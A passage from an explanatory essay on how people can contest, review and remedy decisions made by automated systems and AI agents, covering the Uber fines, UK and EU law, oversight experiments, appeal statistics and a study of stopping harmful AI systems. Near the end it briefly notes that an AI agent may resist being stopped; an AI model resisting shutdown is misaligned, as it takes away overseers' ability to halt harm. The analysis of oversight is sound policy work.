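Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also said its policies included human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of a fine but not to what Uber owed each of those drivers,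 and it leaves out drivers suspended over suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October 2026.

The drivers gained rather little from the decision. The authority found that Uber had broken the law, and Uber has stopped the conduct, which helps its current drivers. The French authority informed the complainants of the outcome. The fine comes to about 4.8 million euros for each of the 171 complainants, but they receive none of it, because data protection fines punish companies and don't compensate anyone. A driver who lost a month's income in 2019 needed someone to check the ratings then, but PersonalData.IO was still preparing a class action for compensation in August 2026, six years after the first complaint and at least four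 after the conduct ended.

In this case, the company was accountable to the regulator rather than to the drivers. The regulator was conscientious and the penalty was severe, but the decision did not give any driver a hearing about their own account.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required Uber to give six drivers specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated systems. It made a similar order against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In a related case, four drivers challenged the loss of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud. Turki reports that the court ruled in favour of three of them on the question of human involvement. Uber had reviewers, but they failed at two of the steps that make a review worthwhile: nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

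These drivers needed the law on access to data before they could use the law on decisions, so even people who don't much mind whether a human or a machine decides have reason to worry about the proposed limits on access.

### How organisations push back

In the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, challenges came from affected individuals, public-interest groups, unions and regulators. The French complaint against Uber eventually involved all four. Few drivers could have sustained it alone, because organisations tend to resist challenges strongly.

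Some organisations deny responsibility. When a customer complained about wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". This excuse is more tempting with an AI agent because it chooses its own steps. The landlord might blame the agent for the notice, and the software company might blame the landlord for his one-line instruction.

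Others deny the harm. An executive at NEDA, an American eating-disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its wellness chatbot, until evidence confirmed them. Organisations also defend the system as more objective than people, or blame the people who use it. In Detroit, a woman who was eight months pregnant was falsely accused because of a wrong facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes correct. The American health insurer UnitedHealth has argued that its algorithm only advises human decision-makers. In Europe, a similar argument could also mean that Article 22 does not apply to a decision.

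Another tactic is to block the route a person would use to complain. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York, and Arkansas tried to make people finish its internal appeals before going to court over their care hours. Courts rejected both arguments, but the challengers had to spend time and money answering them.

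A dispute in Idaho shows how secrecy and delay can combine to hinder a challenge. The state used a formula to set care budgets for people on Medicaid, and when some of them challenged cuts to their budgets, it claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs stopped trying to prove that the formula was wrong and argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts. That argument succeeded, and in 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement for the system. By 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state still hadn't fully put it in place.

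Pi and colleagues conclude from cases like this that challengers often do better by attacking the procedure than by debating the algorithm on the organisation's own terms, and that they should expect a second struggle over whether the organisation does what it promised. The first lesson supports spelling out the steps of a challenge in law. The tenant can easily show that nobody answered a letter within fourteen days, while an expert might need months to show that the payment matching is unreliable. But the Idaho plaintiffs won on procedure and still waited nine years, so a right to a fair process needs someone to enforce the result.

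Organisations sometimes change a system before they settle with the people who complained. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats after media scrutiny and pressure from regulators, while individual lawsuits were still unresolved. The restriction benefited later users, much as the end of automatic suspensions benefits today's Uber drivers.

### Gaps in the United Kingdom

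The United Kingdom has already moved in the direction the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A covers significant decisions taken without "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations may take other automated decisions more freely, but Article 22C requires them to tell people about the decision and allow those people to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

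This may be a fair exchange for the tenant. The UK rules make it easier to use the agent and list the safeguards more clearly than the old Article 22 did. But a minister can adjust the definition the safeguards depend on, so the tenant's immunity against losing them is fairly weak.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses when it examined AI regulation. In one session, according to Computer Weekly, Michael Birtwistle told the committee that "AI is regulated in the UK, but only incidentally and not well". The committee agreed in substance in its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the law patchy and confused, with several regulators each dealing with some harms from AI and nobody coordinating them. As a result, some people will be harmed and have no way to get redress. People often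 don't know that AI affected them, and large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

One of the committee's examples was AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. If a manager then makes the decision with some genuine thought, Article 22C doesn't apply, so the worker can't use it to contest the flag. A private tenant in the UK might have to work out whether a wrongful notice is a matter for the data protection regulator, a housing body or a court, and each could plausibly refer the tenant to one of the others.

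The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without commitments. A new regulator would help with coordination, but if it dealt only with systems and companies, it could leave individual complainants in roughly the same position as the French drivers.

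Some legislators regulate one field at a time. California's SB 947, which became law in September 2026, covers employers' use of automated systems in decisions about workers. A law for a single field can set out steps that suit that field, but an employment law does not help someone challenge a landlord's decision.

### Would these rights reach an agent's ordinary actions?

All of these laws refer to decisions, but much of what an agent does looks more like office work. In the landlord's case, assuming the flats are in an EU country, the law would probably treat the agent's actions differently from one another, even though they followed from the same instruction on the same morning.

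The notice ending the tenancy is the easiest case. It has serious effects, and software decided to send it. The landlord hadn't considered this tenant or looked at the account, though he could argue that typing "Deal with the late rent" made him involved. If a general instruction like that counted as human involvement, almost no agent's decision would be solely automated, and Article 22 would lose most of its purpose.

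Rejecting the applicant is similar to refusing a loan, so the SCHUFA ruling should help, though it is open to argument whether losing one flat is significant enough.

The false report to the screening service is harder to contest. When the agent sends it, this looks like a transfer of data rather than a decision, and the tenant isn't harmed until another landlord reads it. The tenant would do better to use the GDPR's rights to see and correct personal data, which don't depend on anyone having made a decision.

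Nobody recorded a refusal for the hundred and sixty people whose enquiries the agent never answered. A case from August 2026 offers some encouragement. A Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before it would visit a customer's home. PPC Land takes this and similar cases to mean that the consequence for a person matters more than what the technology is called. That seems the right approach for agents too. But an unanswered email is a small consequence for each person, even when the hundred and sixty together have lost a real chance of a home.

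Businesses get less protection. If an AI agent misreads a web page and sends an order to the wrong supplier, the company that lost the order can't rely on Article 22, which protects only people.

The AI Act fits agents worse than the GDPR does, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose. Annex III covers scoring people's creditworthiness but not private letting or evictions, so the landlord's agent probably isn't high-risk when it sends the notice. It might become high-risk if he tells it to score applicants' finances. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose in this way takes on a provider's duties, so a single typed instruction could give the landlord those duties.

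The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and share technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendments, this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company could say this in its terms of service, and the landlord would then owe the applicant an explanation but have no right under the Act to the documents he might need to provide one. The Joint Committee had a similar worry about developers in the UK.

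The European Union's amendments mention agentic AI in a list of codes for classifying the organisations qualified to assess AI systems before they go on sale. An assessor with the right code might notice that the agent matches payments badly, but the tenant would still need a right that applies to what the agent did, whether it sent a notice, filed a report or left a message unanswered.

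## Whether human review helps the person who asks for it

Suppose the law does cover the notice, and the property manager has to answer the tenant's challenge. The manager compares the bank statement with the agent's record of two missing payments and sides with the agent. A right to human review is worth little if this happens often. Researchers have mostly studied people who routinely check an AI system's output, and the results are discouraging. Someone who reviews a complaint works under different conditions, some of which are better.

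### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and give four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

A reviewer has causal power if they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. They lack it if the stop button is broken or if everyone ignores their recommendations.

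A person has epistemic access if they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it, even if there is much else they don't know.

Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles can lose this ability if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

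An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the overseer should consider everyone with a stake in the decision, including the people it affects.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. A manager who knows the notice is wrong and could withdraw it, but leaves it in place to please the landlord, is fully responsible but doesn't help the tenant.

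A complaint helps most with epistemic access, because the tenant identifies the disputed payments and encloses the evidence. It probably also helps with self-control, because the manager has a single letter to read with a question in it, rather than the thirtieth in a series of similar notices.

A reviewer may have less causal power because they arrive after the decision. For example, a manager who agrees with a rejected applicant three weeks later can't offer them the flat if somebody else has moved in. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, calls such reviewers second-degree overseers and warns that they can lack competence or have bad incentives, just like the people who shape the original decision.

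A complaint doesn't make the reviewer better intentioned and may make them less so, because upholding it means telling the landlord that the agent he pays for made a mistake, and perhaps that the manager approved it.

### Experiments on overruling an AI system

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an early and influential experiment on bail. Green and Chen analysed the answers of 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants whom American courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. A control group saw only the profiles. The others also saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had trained on real cases.

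Green and Chen already knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so they could score all 13,850 predictions:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 0% for someone who kept to the terms earns the full reward of 1, and a prediction of 50% earns 0.75. A false positive means predicting a risk of at least 50% for a defendant who kept to the terms.

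| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the score outperformed it. Participants couldn't tell how accurate it was, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

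They also followed the score more closely for Black defendants than for white defendants when it was higher than the control group's average prediction. Green and Chen measured the score's influence by how far people moved from that average towards the score, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it. The influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

The participants were not judges, and the profiles contained only the five facts that the model had used, plus race and gender, so they had very little to add. The tenant's reviewer is in a very different position, with a bank statement that the agent never saw. But more information doesn't always help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study of real judges in which the less accurate ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although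 the address predicted misconduct poorly. The review also warns that much of the research in this field is of low quality.

This seems to affect professionals too. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of system they had.

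Participants followed the fair system and the generic system equally often. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair system removed this bias, while the generic system led to bias against both women and Italians. Participants earned money if the people they chose performed well, so they had some reason to follow a system that discriminated. A letting manager whose bonus depends on the rent collected has a similar reason. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

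This study is discouraging for an applicant who suspects discrimination, because knowing that a system discriminated didn't make people more willing to overrule it. It is less relevant to the tenant's dispute, because whether the tenant paid is a question of fact and the landlord has no legitimate interest in getting it wrong.

Other experiments suggest that small obstacles affect how well people review AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. If a manager needs eleven clicks to withdraw a notice and only one to uphold it, some tenants will lose because of the extra clicks.

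Expertise and explanations only partly protect reviewers from being misled by an AI system. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with simple, readable explanations. A clear explanation of why the agent flagged the rent as missing could similarly make the manager less inclined to check.

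### Why a complaint can improve the odds

Some of these failures occur because the human reviewer is less accurate than the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical medical system called DocBot that is right for 90% of patients, while doctors are right for 80%. The doctors may therefore not know when to overrule it.

Suppose that each patient either has a disease or doesn't, and that the doctor's mistakes are independent of DocBot's. The doctor and DocBot will disagree on 26 out of 100 patients. DocBot will be right in 18 of these cases and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always overrules DocBot when they disagree therefore reduces accuracy from 90% to 80%.

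Now suppose the doctor sees only patients who have complained, and DocBot was wrong about half of them. Out of 100 such patients, the doctor and DocBot disagree about 50, and the doctor is right about 40 of those 50. With the same skill and habit of overruling, the doctor now raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. Overruling helps whenever the system's error rate on the reviewed cases is higher than the reviewer's.

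This may be the best reason to expect more from a review on request than from routine approval. It also fits a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI system was better than the people and improved it where it wasn't. As agents improve, routine checking may therefore do more harm than good, but reviewing complaints can remain useful as long as the complaints pick out cases the agent is likely to have got wrong.

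They may not do so for risk scores, because applicants can only guess whether theirs is wrong.

The reviewer's mistakes also have to be reasonably independent of the agent's. A manager who settles the dispute by looking at the rent account will repeat the agent's error, because the error is in the account. Even a manager with better evidence may lean towards the first answer they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this among the biases that weaken oversight, since people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

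Changing the order of the work is a partial answer. The EDPS describes a "four-eyes" arrangement in which two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's conclusions. The landlord could adapt this by having the manager read the tenant's letter and the bank records and write down a view before reading the agent's reasoning. The manager would still know from the complaint that the agent had sent a notice, but wouldn't start from the agent's explanation.

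The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted reviewers to form their own view, and Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they must be able to act on it in the time available.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, drew a harsher conclusion from research of this kind. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, requiring oversight may do more harm than good, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, cite the person checking it as a safeguard, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

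The argument has four steps: people oversee algorithms badly, policies still require human oversight, the requirement reassures the public and the agency, and the agency then uses systems it could not otherwise have defended. The experiments support the first step fairly well, at least for routine checks. In-Mind reports strong evidence for the third, since people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, and may trust it more even if the human changes nothing.

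The last step is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the reassurance. But Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how nominal review can accompany serious harm. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where they differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but internal targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many staff approved notices without a proper check. They had the power to stop a notice and understood enough to do so, but management had given them the wrong intentions.

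The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave. Some are less harmful when a review begins with a complaint.

| Mistaken assumption | What a complaint changes |
|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | It can reveal a condition they missed, such as a wrong flat number |
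| The system will pass unusual cases to a human | The affected person passes the case on instead |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Little, if the reviewer sees the agent's answer first |
| A decision isn't automated if a human supervises | Nothing |
| The human has authority to decide | Nothing |
| A human and a machine together do better | It brings in evidence that neither had |
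| The human has the means to override the system | Nothing |
| Explanations improve oversight | The affected person can compare the explanation with the facts |
| Oversight makes up for a defective system | It helps only those who complain |
| The human knows what to do | It tells the reviewer what to check |
| The human is able to do it | There are fewer cases, so each can have more time |
| The human has fitting intentions | Nothing |

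The rows marked "nothing" mostly concern power and motive, and an example from Poland shows how much these matter. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. An adviser might therefore have left the result unchanged even when a jobseeker made an excellent case for changing it.

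Green's argument can also apply to a complaints desk. A landlord who receives one complaint for every thousand actions might advertise that 99.9% of tenants are satisfied with the agent. Before making that claim, the landlord would need evidence that the desk works, much as Green wanted proof that people could oversee a system before any policy relied on them. The EDPS describes a method used in airport-style security. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners check, and tells them at once whether they caught each one. The landlord could also add a few invented complaints with known answers to the manager's pile. If the manager rejects a valid one, the landlord learns that the desk can reject valid complaints, which a satisfaction figure would not show.

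### Success among those who appeal

Organisations that publish figures on appeals usually choose the success rate, which critics often quote against them. This rate is easy to misread. Suppose landlords using one screening service reject 100,000 applicants in a year, 5,000 of them by mistake. Two hundred applicants appeal and 160 win.

success rate = successful appeals ÷ appeals = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

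protection rate = mistakes corrected ÷ all mistakes = 160 ÷ 5,000 = 3.2%

The success rate of appeals doesn't show how often the service is wrong or how many of its mistakes get corrected. Four out of five appeals succeed, but 5% of all decisions are wrong, and appeals correct hardly any of them. The 200 people who appealed were probably those who had noticed an obvious mistake and could prove it.

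If the service then makes appeals much easier, so that 10,000 people appeal and 2,500 win, the success rate drops to 25% but the protection rate rises to 50%. A high success rate may therefore mean that appeals are too hard to make. It might also mean that reviewers give in to anyone who persists, so the figures are informative only if somebody checks whether the winners deserved to win.

The protection rate is a better measure than the success rate of whether review helps the people an agent affects, but calculating it requires an estimate of how many mistakes affected people who did not appeal. A company that publishes its success rate without this estimate gives the public very little information about whether review helps.

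There are many reasons people don't ask for human review. Some, like many residents in the Dutch survey, don't know they have a right to human intervention. Others know but decide it isn't worth the trouble. That can be sensible for an unanswered email, but it is more worrying for an eviction.

### A million actions a day

How much work human review takes depends heavily on which actions people review. Suppose the property-software company's agents take a million actions a day across all its customers, and a reviewer works eight hours without a break.

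If a system takes a million actions a day, spending 10 seconds approving each one would take about 2,778 hours, the work of 347 full-time reviewers. If people contest 0.1% of the actions, there are 1,000 challenges a day. At 20 minutes each, these take about 333 hours, the work of 42 reviewers. Reviewing only the contested actions therefore requires about an eighth as many reviewers and gives each case 120 times as long.

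Ten seconds is hardly enough to read a termination notice, let alone to find out whether the agent was right to send it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents produce plans, messages and records faster than people can absorb them, so users tend to stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent puts in front of them. Software developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says. All 347 reviewers might therefore catch fewer mistakes than the 42.

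Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on automation weakens the skills that oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary, but the concern also applies to complaint reviewers. If the agent matches every payment for five years, the company may have nobody left who can reconcile a rent account by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating the work and deliberately maintaining people's skills in the underlying task. The company could have each reviewer process some accounts without the agent every month.

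More fundamentally, the 42 reviewers see only the actions that people challenge. If 1% of actions are wrong, the agents make 10,000 mistakes a day. Even if all 1,000 challenges were justified and the reviewers got every one right, 9,000 mistakes would remain. Many of these would be trivial, but others would affect people who never ask for a review, such as an applicant who doesn't know that a report exists or a tenant who moved out because the letter looked official.

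### People who never complain

Critics object that individual rights put the work of getting mistakes corrected on the people least able to do it. To use a right of review, a person has to notice the mistake, find out where to write, send a clear letter and wait. A tenant who works nights, reads English poorly or is afraid of the landlord may fail at any of these. Huq's point that wealth and class may decide who appeals is a version of this objection. If the company corrects only the faults that confident customers report, an agent's mistakes could become concentrated among people who don't report them.

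This is a serious objection to relying on complaints alone, but a weaker one to the right itself, since the tenant who works nights gains nothing if the other tenants lose theirs. Each of the three common replies covers a different group of people who don't complain.

Automatic review means that a person examines certain decisions even if nobody objects. If 500 of the million daily actions were as serious as ending a tenancy, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take another 21 people. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should refer a case to a human when, for example, official records conflict with the income a person declared. A property agent could do the same when a payment for the exact rent arrives with the wrong flat number.

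Automatic review, like routine review, gives the manager no letter from the tenant. The manager could look at the account for the full 20 minutes and still see two months' rent missing. Automatic review would work better if the reviewer first phoned the tenant and asked whether the rent had been paid. The tenant would then supply the evidence without needing to know about any right or procedure. Some tenants won't answer, but the call takes most of the burden off those who do.

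Sampling means checking a selection of the remaining actions. Checking another 500 a day would take 21 more reviewers, for a total of 84, still under a quarter of the 347. At an error rate of 1%, the added reviewers would find about five mistakes a day, which does little for the other 9,000 or so people. The sample is useful for estimating how many mistakes there are and, from that, the protection rate.

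A random sample is poor at finding rare faults. Suppose that one bank shortens payment references, causing the agents to misread 100 payments a day. A sample of 500 in every million would include one of these about every 20 days, by which time the fault would have affected 2,000 people. If only one in a hundred of them complained, the company would hear about it roughly once a day. Complaints are a good way to detect this kind of fault because they come from people who have noticed it.

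When people can't tell that they have been harmed, as with the applicants, the sample has to be chosen more carefully. The EDPS recommends drawing it from a range of groups and checking more closely where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. It also acknowledges that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened. A tenant has no right to be included in the sample, and the EDPS acknowledges that people left out may have no route to redress.

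Collective complaint lets one person or an association complain on behalf of many. It suits faults that repeat, as software faults usually do. Once the manager finds that the agent misread a transfer with a wrong flat number, the company can search every account for similar errors, which helps tenants who never complained. The search takes little effort with software, so the company has little excuse for treating the first complaint as one tenant's problem. Collective complaint works less well for a tenant whose situation is unusual, since nobody else's complaint will resemble theirs.

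All three replies depend on the company's willingness to look for its own mistakes, and the professionals in the Italian and German study tended to put their employer first. Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers are fallible and may have the wrong incentives. His principles include limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and accountability in court. He has mainly public bodies in mind, and a landlord with sixty flats can't appoint a panel. But the software company could appoint one, and it could pay its reviewers the same whether they uphold a notice or withdraw it.

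## Remedy: stopping, undoing and compensating

Suppose the manager reads the bank statement, accepts that the tenant paid, and writes to say that the notice was a mistake. But the screening service still lists the tenant as owing two months' rent, the tenant has put down a deposit on another flat, and the agent will misread the transfer again next month. Remedy means dealing with these problems once a challenge succeeds, though one form of it, a pause, has to start before anyone knows who is right.

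### Five remedies for one notice

A pause suspends the disputed action while somebody considers the challenge. The two months in the notice stop running, and the agent doesn't advertise the flat.

Reversal cancels the action. The landlord withdraws the notice and the tenancy carries on as before. This is usually the best remedy for the tenant and the cheapest for the landlord, if the tenant hasn't moved out.

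Correction deals with whatever the agent passed on to other people, which here means the report to the screening service.

Compensation covers losses that the other remedies do not repair, such as the deposit on the second flat and the days the tenant took off work to look for it.

The last remedy is to fix the system for everyone. The software company corrects the payment matching, so the agent stops sending wrong notices to other tenants too.

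A person can get one of these remedies without getting the others. Uber's automatic suspensions ended for everyone, but the drivers who had complained did not recover their lost income. A landlord may well start by offering a change of this kind, because it costs him nothing and sounds generous. The tenant should accept it and still ask for the other remedies.

### The report the landlord can't take back

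The same error produced both the notice and the report. The notice has force only because the landlord can end the tenancy, so he can cancel it with a letter. The report, however, is in a database that belongs to somebody else. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists effects that remain no matter where in an AI agent's machinery somebody halts it: messages already sent, orders and payments already placed, entries in calendars and databases, and changed records.

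Suppose the landlord takes three weeks to withdraw the notice. By then the service has sold the report to four other landlords, two of whom have turned the tenant down. To repair this, the landlord must retract the report, the service must correct its record and tell the four buyers, and the two who refused the tenant must reconsider. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks. Neither article requires the two landlords to reconsider, and they have probably let their flats to other people by now.

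It helps to make the correction where everybody looks. Perez recounts a 2014 case at the EU's Court of Justice involving a Spanish man whose name still brought up a twelve-year-old newspaper notice in Google's results. The Court ruled that a search engine may have to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper can lawfully keep the page. Similarly, one correction at the screening service reaches every landlord who searches later, but not those who already bought the report.

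The service may also have trained its risk-scoring model on the false debt, in which case deleting the record wouldn't change the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which had trained face-recognition software on users' photographs without proper consent, to delete the models as well as the data. The tenant couldn't reasonably ask for that over one wrong record among millions. The request would be fair if a fault had put thousands of false debts into the training data, but outsiders would find it hard to check that the service had deleted the model. Perez points out that the Commission relied on Everalbum's own sworn statement that it had complied.

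### Acts that nobody can undo

Some actions leave nothing to reverse. If the tenant moves out and the landlord lets the flat to another family, he can give it back only by evicting people who did nothing wrong. The tenant's daughter can't sit her exams again as though she had stayed near her school. There is an argument that the entitlement must therefore begin earlier:

1. The entitlement exists to protect important interests, such as a person's home.
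2. Some actions destroy such an interest in a way that no later remedy restores.
3. For those actions, a right that begins only afterwards does not protect the interest.
4. Therefore the entitlement must include some protection before those actions take effect.

One objection is that the third premise leaves out deterrence. If wrongful evictions cost the landlord enough, he will check before he sends notices, and the tenants will be protected in advance without having a right to that protection. Deterrence works when people sue and defendants can pay, but it works poorly for the rejected applicant, who may never find out about the error, and for losses so hard to value that a court awards little.

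Almost everything is irreversible in some respect, since even the time someone spent writing to the landlord can't be recovered. If the argument covered every such loss, the agent would have to wait for permission to do anything. It supports prior protection only where the loss is both serious and hard to repair. In Eldridge's case, the agency had to give its reasons and let him reply before it stopped his benefits. This suggests that modest prior protection is workable even when the full hearing comes later.

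Perez proposes delaying when certain actions become final. A bank transfer could wait before settlement, a deleted file could stay recoverable, and a message could sit in a queue. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. The report to the screening service is a good candidate for delay because it is harder to undo than the notice. Holding it for a week does the landlord no harm, though other landlords go a week longer without a warning that might be true.

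A delay helps the tenant only if the tenant knows about it. If the agent holds the report for a week but shows it only to the landlord, the landlord sees two missing payments and releases it. The protection belongs to the tenant if the agent also writes to them at the start of the week and a reply from the tenant stops the report.

### When to pause

Nobody knows at the outset whether the tenant is right, and a pause is unfair to the landlord if the rent really is missing. Courts face the same difficulty when someone asks for an interim injunction, an order that holds things still until the trial. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula. Applied here, a reviewer should grant the pause if

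p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the challenge is right, H is the harm to a challenger who is right but gets no pause, and C is the cost of a pause that turns out to be undeserved.

Suppose a wrongful eviction costs the tenant 20,000 euros, as before, and an undeserved pause costs the landlord a month's rent of 1,000 euros. The pause is worth granting if the tenant has at least about a 5% chance of being right, so a tenant with any bank statement should get a pause.

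A pause is harder to justify in the applicant's case. Suppose losing this flat would cost the applicant 500 euros, because other flats are available, and keeping it empty for a month's review would cost the landlord 1,000. A pause would be justified only if the applicant had at least a two-thirds chance of being right. If the review took two days, the empty flat would cost about 67 euros, and a 12% chance would be enough. Pauses are easier to justify when reviews are quick, which is another reason why a month is too long to answer an applicant.

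The formula is easy to abuse, because a very large H justifies a pause on almost no evidence. Perez notes that the US Supreme Court has rejected the "possibility" of irreparable harm as enough for an injunction. A tenant should have to say what would happen without the pause and why it couldn't be put right later, which isn't difficult for somebody about to lose a home.

### Four dimensions of a stop

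Perez argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice, and analyses it along four dimensions. People usually picture a stop as a button, and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions one.

Technical affordances are what a system lets someone stop, how fast, and with what side effects. The landlord's software might let him cancel one notice or block all notices. If it only lets him close the whole account, doing so would also block a message about a broken boiler.

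Interruption authority covers who may stop what, under which conditions and over whose objection. A manager may have a cancel button, for example, but be under orders not to use it without approval from a landlord who is on holiday.

An epistemic trigger is evidence that justifies stopping. One disputed payment seems enough to pause one notice. Five disputed payments in a week, all with wrong flat numbers, should perhaps be enough to pause every notice that depends on payment matching.

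Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts in deciding whether to stop an AI system. If only the software company's error reports count, a tenant's bank statement can't lead to a stop, however convincing it is.

The building can do well on three of these and still fail on the fourth. A fast cancel button, a manager with authority to press it and a clear threshold don't help the tenant if the threshold counts only errors that the software has detected. An AI agent may also resist being stopped, a problem that doesn't arise with a notice waiting in a queue.

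### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also tried to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set 80 aside to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system if anything did, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had registered in advance, and decided some of the hard cases himself.

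He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies withdrawing their own products, and 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the fewest of any kind. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but didn't, and the kind of stop that was missing depended on the harm.

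| Kind of harm | Incidents with a possible but absent stop | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 |
| Societal | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 |
| Informational | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 |
| Physical | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 |

The tenant's loss is mostly economic, which suggests that somebody could stop a notice like this one but nobody has clear authority to require it. Another of his breakdowns seems to conflict with this, because the missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. A landlord's letting software is more like a credit score than a driverless car, at least in how it can be switched off.

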